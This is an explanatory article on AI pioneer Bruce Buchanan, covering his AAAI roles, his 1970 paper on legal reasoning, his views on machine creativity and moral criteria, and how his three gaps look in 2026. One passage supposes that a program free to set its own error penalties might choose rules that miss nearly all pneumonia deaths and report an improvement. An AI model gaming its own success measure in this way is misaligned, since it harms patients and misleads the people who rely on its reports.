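Buchanan helped found the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) while he was still at Stanford. In 1979 he was program chair of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which met every two years and had little organization in between. It was run by volunteers with other jobs, who could easily miss deadlines. The general chair, Raj Reddy, wanted a national society with a permanent staff. *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (Buchanan, 2005) describes a planning meeting that summer between Buchanan, Reddy, Donald Walker and Woody Bledsoe at a restaurant in Menlo Park. Reddy asked Buchanan to help as membership chair.

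The founders had trouble choosing a name because "artificial intelligence" was controversial even among people who worked on it. They kept the term because they couldn't find a better one that most of them would accept. They also hoped that having initials similar to those of the AAAS, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, would give the organization some prestige.

Buchanan was secretary-treasurer from 1986 to 1992. The boom in expert systems, which his work had helped start, had drawn large crowds to the association's conferences and brought in substantial income. He tightened the accounting, partly to make it harder for one or two people to "fly to Rio with all the money". He also worked with the finance committee to find professional managers who could invest in stocks and bonds for a better return.

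As president from 1999 to 2001, he strengthened the committees so they would work through proposals before the governing council met. His presidential address was about creative programs. He also started AI Topics, a website for students, journalists and other members of the public. Many of them had been calling the association's office to ask about recent developments in AI, and Buchanan wanted to collect current answers in one place.

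He later helped preserve the field's history. Stanford Libraries' *Acknowledgement* thanks him and Reid Smith, on behalf of AAAI, for supporting an online collection on early artificial intelligence. AAAI had also supported the preservation of its audio and video recordings with a grant from the National Science Foundation.

By 2005 Buchanan was a fellow of AAAI and of the American College of Medical Informatics, and a member of the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine. He gave his papers to the Computer History Museum in California. The collection, *Bruce G. Buchanan papers*, fills about eight linear feet and dates from 1963 to 2001. It includes reports from the Heuristic Programming Project and material on DENDRAL, MYCIN and EMYCIN, so it is probably more useful for studying his years at Stanford than his work at Pittsburgh.

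## What has he said in public about what AI can do and what it may bring?

Buchanan was writing about how AI might affect society by 1970, before work on MYCIN began. Most of his later public statements were about what programs could do, especially whether they could be creative. He returned to social effects only briefly.

### A computer that argues like a lawyer

Buchanan and Headrick (1970) argued in *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* that lawyers and computer scientists should start working together seriously. Thomas Headrick was a lawyer and a university vice-president. Both men thought that each profession misunderstood the other. Lawyers saw the computer as a storehouse for cases and statutes, while computer scientists imagined that law consisted of correct answers for the machine to find quickly. But lawyers rarely expect a clear answer, and they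 read cases to build an argument for a client.

Their example was *Boston Ice Co. v. Potter*, an old contract case. A customer had left Boston Ice for a rival. Boston Ice then bought the rival and resumed deliveries without telling him, and when he found out he refused to pay. The company's lawyer might argue that delivering the ice was an offer and using it was an acceptance, and might find a case that a water company had won on this ground. But a new resident has no choice of water company, and this customer had already rejected Boston Ice. The lawyer might then argue that the rival's contract had passed to Boston Ice. That could work for interchangeable goods, but perhaps not if the customer was also paying for personal service, so the lawyer would have to go back and ask why the customer had left Boston Ice.

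To do this, a program would have to link facts through rules to the result the client wants, recognize which facts matter, settle conflicts between rules, and find analogies. Buchanan and Headrick looked for beginnings of each ability in existing programs. DENDRAL's heuristic search was one model for working toward a goal. A poker program could repair its own rules. If it had learned to bet high on three of a kind and then found that three deuces didn't justify a high bet, it added an exception. Another program solved the geometric analogies in intelligence tests by searching a list of relations that its programmer had supplied. They found no program that could reinterpret facts as a lawyer does, and they admitted that the best legal analogies often rest on relations nobody would have thought to put into a computer.

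The comparison with DENDRAL was weaker than it looked, because DENDRAL could generate every possible structure and nobody had a generator for legal arguments. Buchanan and Headrick wrote only that a similar method would help if someone could devise it. They expected the attempt to be useful even if it failed, because lawyers would have to state rules they normally follow without noticing, and some might discover that they had no good reason for those rules.

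The article ends with a list of possible social effects, many in opposing pairs. A program that did the routine work might bring good legal service to more people, or it might cost so much that only the wealthy could use it. Lawyers might rely too heavily on a limited system. Young lawyers might lose the routine work that had always taught them judgment. People might push for unambiguous law to suit the machine. Whoever controlled the program might gain so much power that fights over legislation would move from the legislature to the programmers' offices. Buchanan and Headrick declined to say which would happen, because any choice could rest only on "prejudice, hope, fear, and the like".

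Buchanan addressed general readers in a 1984 essay for Encyclopaedia Britannica, "Artificial Intelligence: Toward Machines that Think". In a 1988 chapter he treated AI as an experimental science, as he and Shortliffe had done in the preface to their book on MYCIN.

### Creativity as search

In his presidential address to AAAI in 2000, Buchanan took the same experimental approach to creativity. He said that creativity is "not a mystery" and needs no noncomputable ingredient called intuition. He was answering the argument that if nobody can give a mechanical account of creativity, then human minds are not symbol-manipulating machines and AI can't reproduce all of human thought.

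Buchanan admitted that people disagree about what creativity is, but he took a working definition from Margaret Boden, who has written widely on creativity and computers. She defines a creative idea as one that is new, either to the person or to history, and valuable by the standards of a social group. Buchanan argued that once people can state their criteria for calling a person creative, programmers can write them into a program. He cited Marvin Minsky's "puzzle principle", which holds that a computer can solve any problem by trial and error if it can recognize a solution.

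Minsky's principle doesn't specify how long the trial and error will take, and recognizing a creative idea may be as hard as producing one. Buchanan conceded the second point in *An AI Model of Creativity*, a 2008 restatement of his views. A program can't determine whether an idea is new without information about what people already know, or whether it is valuable without information about what they value. Lenat's program AM once flagged numbers with unusually many divisors as interesting. Mathematicians at Stanford had to search the literature before they found that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them decades earlier.

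The address sorted existing accounts of creativity into four classes:

- **Combinatorial** programs join known elements and test the results. David Cope's music program put together phrases from Bach's chorales, starting a new phrase on the note where the last one ended.
- **Heuristic search**, as in DENDRAL, tests candidates before they are complete.
- **Transformational** programs change the range of possible ideas, often by analogy. A biologist who treats DNA as a string of letters can borrow ideas about copying, matching and editing from computing.
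- **Layered search** adds a second search above the first. The upper program looks for a better vocabulary, method or standard of success for the lower one to use.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had described three kinds of algorithm for creativity and claimed there could be no others. Buchanan said all three were forms of the first two classes, and that Johnson-Laird had left out analogy and the metalevel, the level at which a program reasons about its own methods, concepts and criteria. Buchanan thought the metalevel was the key to more creative programs. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used it in the 1950s. The program scored a position by adding up weighted features of the board, and it chose which features to count as well as adjusting their weights.

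In 2008 Buchanan reduced the idea to two steps. The first is to run an ordinary problem-solving program and see whether any of its solutions are creative. The second, if the program finds no good solution, is to change its framework and run it again. This might mean adding a feature, dropping an assumption or letting a quantity be negative. His historical example was Bernhard Riemann, who arrived at a new geometry by denying that parallel lines never meet.

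A puzzle from the 1970 article shows why this can help. The task is to cover a checkerboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. If a program's description of the board includes only which squares are next to each other, it may try one layout after another. Adding color to the description makes it obvious that the task is impossible. Each domino covers one red and one black square, but the missing corners are the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other.

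The right addition is hard to find. With 20 features to include or leave out, a program has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible descriptions, and it may have to attempt the problem under many of them. Buchanan was optimistic because computers had become fast enough to try thousands of frameworks. He also wanted programs to borrow concepts from other fields, as August Kekulé did when he brought the idea of a ring into chemistry to explain benzene. But the upper program has a framework too, and can't try color unless it has some way to arrive at it. Buchanan claimed only that metalevel search would "partly" answer the complaint that programs solve just the problems people design them for.

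### Harold Cohen's objection

Harold Cohen, a painter, wrote AARON, a program that composed and colored its own pictures. Each picture was different, and Buchanan called the program creative, but Cohen disagreed. When pressed, Cohen said that what mattered was the ability to move forward and introduce new material, which included learning from past work and changing the criteria for judging it. AARON worked from a fixed palette of 800 colors and rules that kept it from painting faces green. It could not reconsider those rules, and nothing it learned from one picture carried over to the next.

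Buchanan answered that AARON's framework was fixed but very large, and that its work within that framework was imaginative enough to count as creative. He didn't dispute what Cohen said the program lacked, and in the same address he asked for memory of past work and freedom from a fixed framework, among other improvements. They disagreed mainly about how much a program must do to be called creative.

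Cohen later softened his position. He placed AARON well above "creative napkin folding" and accepted that it was creative with a small "c", in a remark that Buchanan quotes in the 2008 paper. Buchanan also distinguished small-c creativity, which produces clever new ideas within an existing framework, from big-C Creativity, which changes the framework. He thought there was no sharp line between creative and ordinary search, and gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched about 200 million combinations of moves and found one that startled Kasparov because it did not look like a computer's move.

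### Moral criteria

Buchanan named three limitations of programs in 2000: they did not accumulate experience, they worked within fixed frameworks, and they could not transfer concepts and methods from one program to another.

In discussing the first gap, Buchanan suggested that a program could store explicit knowledge of cultural norms, including moral preferences. It could then recognize, when reasoning about its own choices, that some solutions are "morally unacceptable, even though technically feasible". People could inspect and dispute these preferences, as they could the rules that MYCIN showed in its explanations. But Buchanan said the fundamental problem was for people to understand and define the criteria themselves.

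Elsewhere in the address, Buchanan said he also wanted programs to reflect on their values and change them, as the Impressionists did when they gave up realism as the main aim of painting. This makes the preceding proposal harder to carry out, and he did not say which values a program should be free to change. In his pneumonia research, the rules that were right most often missed nearly all the deaths. A program that could set its own penalties for errors might choose those rules and report an improvement.

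Buchanan ended the address by asking whether creative programs could help with problems that seem impossibly hard, what they might teach people about their own thinking, and whether people would use them to relieve suffering and protect the planet.

### Social effects

In 2005 Buchanan wrote a short history of AI for the association's twenty-fifth anniversary. Near the end he said that success brought more responsibility to consider how the technology would affect society. He named job displacement, failures of autonomous machines, loss of privacy and the place of humans in the universe. He wrote that researchers must take their critics' concerns seriously and educate decision makers and the public so that they can plan. He also asked researchers to remain "reverent" toward the intelligence they were trying to understand and reproduce.

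He set these concerns against benefits he didn't want to give up, including less drudgery at work, safer manufacturing and travel, and better decisions about the environment. The passage is only a paragraph long and doesn't explain how any of the harms might come about or what governments should do. The 1970 article was more specific. Its point about young lawyers, for instance, describes how a profession could lose expertise even if the machines worked well.

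None of this is a warning that people might lose control of AI. The 1970 article, the presidential address and the 2005 history do not discuss machines that resist correction or pursue goals against people's wishes. "Failures of autonomous machines" comes closest, but a machine can fail simply by breaking down or making a mistake. Buchanan and Headrick did write about control in 1970, but they were worried about the people who would control the program.

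### The three gaps in 2026

In 2026, Buchanan appeared on Tom Mitchell's podcast about the history of machine learning. Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote his doctoral thesis under Buchanan at Stanford. In a February lecture, *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell (2026) plays a clip in which Buchanan recalls how Meta-DENDRAL found its rules for ketoandrostanes from fewer than a dozen spectra. To his group's knowledge, this was the first time a refereed journal had published the result of a symbolic learning program. The full interview, *From Philosophy to Machine Learning with Bruce Buchanan*, came out on May 18, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab highlights the same achievement in its description. In the clip, Buchanan discusses the 1970s and offers no opinion of present-day AI.

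Meta-DENDRAL could learn from so few examples because its builders had supplied much of the chemistry. Most current systems rely on far more data. According to Mitchell, researchers spent fifty years trying to write intelligent programs by hand, then discovered about a decade ago that training them worked much better.

This has greatly narrowed the first of Buchanan's gaps, accumulation. He had imagined libraries of explicit knowledge and solved problems, but developers instead remove words from ordinary text and train a network to predict them. Nobody has to label the examples, so the whole web can serve as training material. The resulting models draw on much of what people have written, including about customs and morals. Buchanan did not foresee how far this would go, and neither did a researcher interviewed in August 2026 on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, who said of the progress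 made by such training, "I never would've dreamed it."

Transfer has improved too. A 2017 paper that advanced machine translation introduced the transformer, a network design that now underlies nearly all large language models. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, recalls in Mitchell's lecture that a network trained to fill in missing words proved useful for all kinds of language tasks. Buchanan had thought programs would need compatible vocabularies before they could share knowledge. A single model trained on many subjects largely avoids that problem.

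Progress on fixed frameworks is harder to judge. Samuel had to list the features his checkers program could choose from, whereas a modern network learns features from data. In 2012 one such network cut the error rate on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in pictures, from about 25% to about 16%. Its designers still chose its structure and the measure of success. As of 2026, language models can write programs, test them and try another approach when one fails, which is close to the search Buchanan described in 2008.

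His proposal for moral criteria has fared differently. A trained network stores what it has learned as numbers, so a critic can't open it and read a list of its moral preferences. Developers can write such a list and train a model to follow it, but they still have to decide what belongs on it and check that the model follows it.
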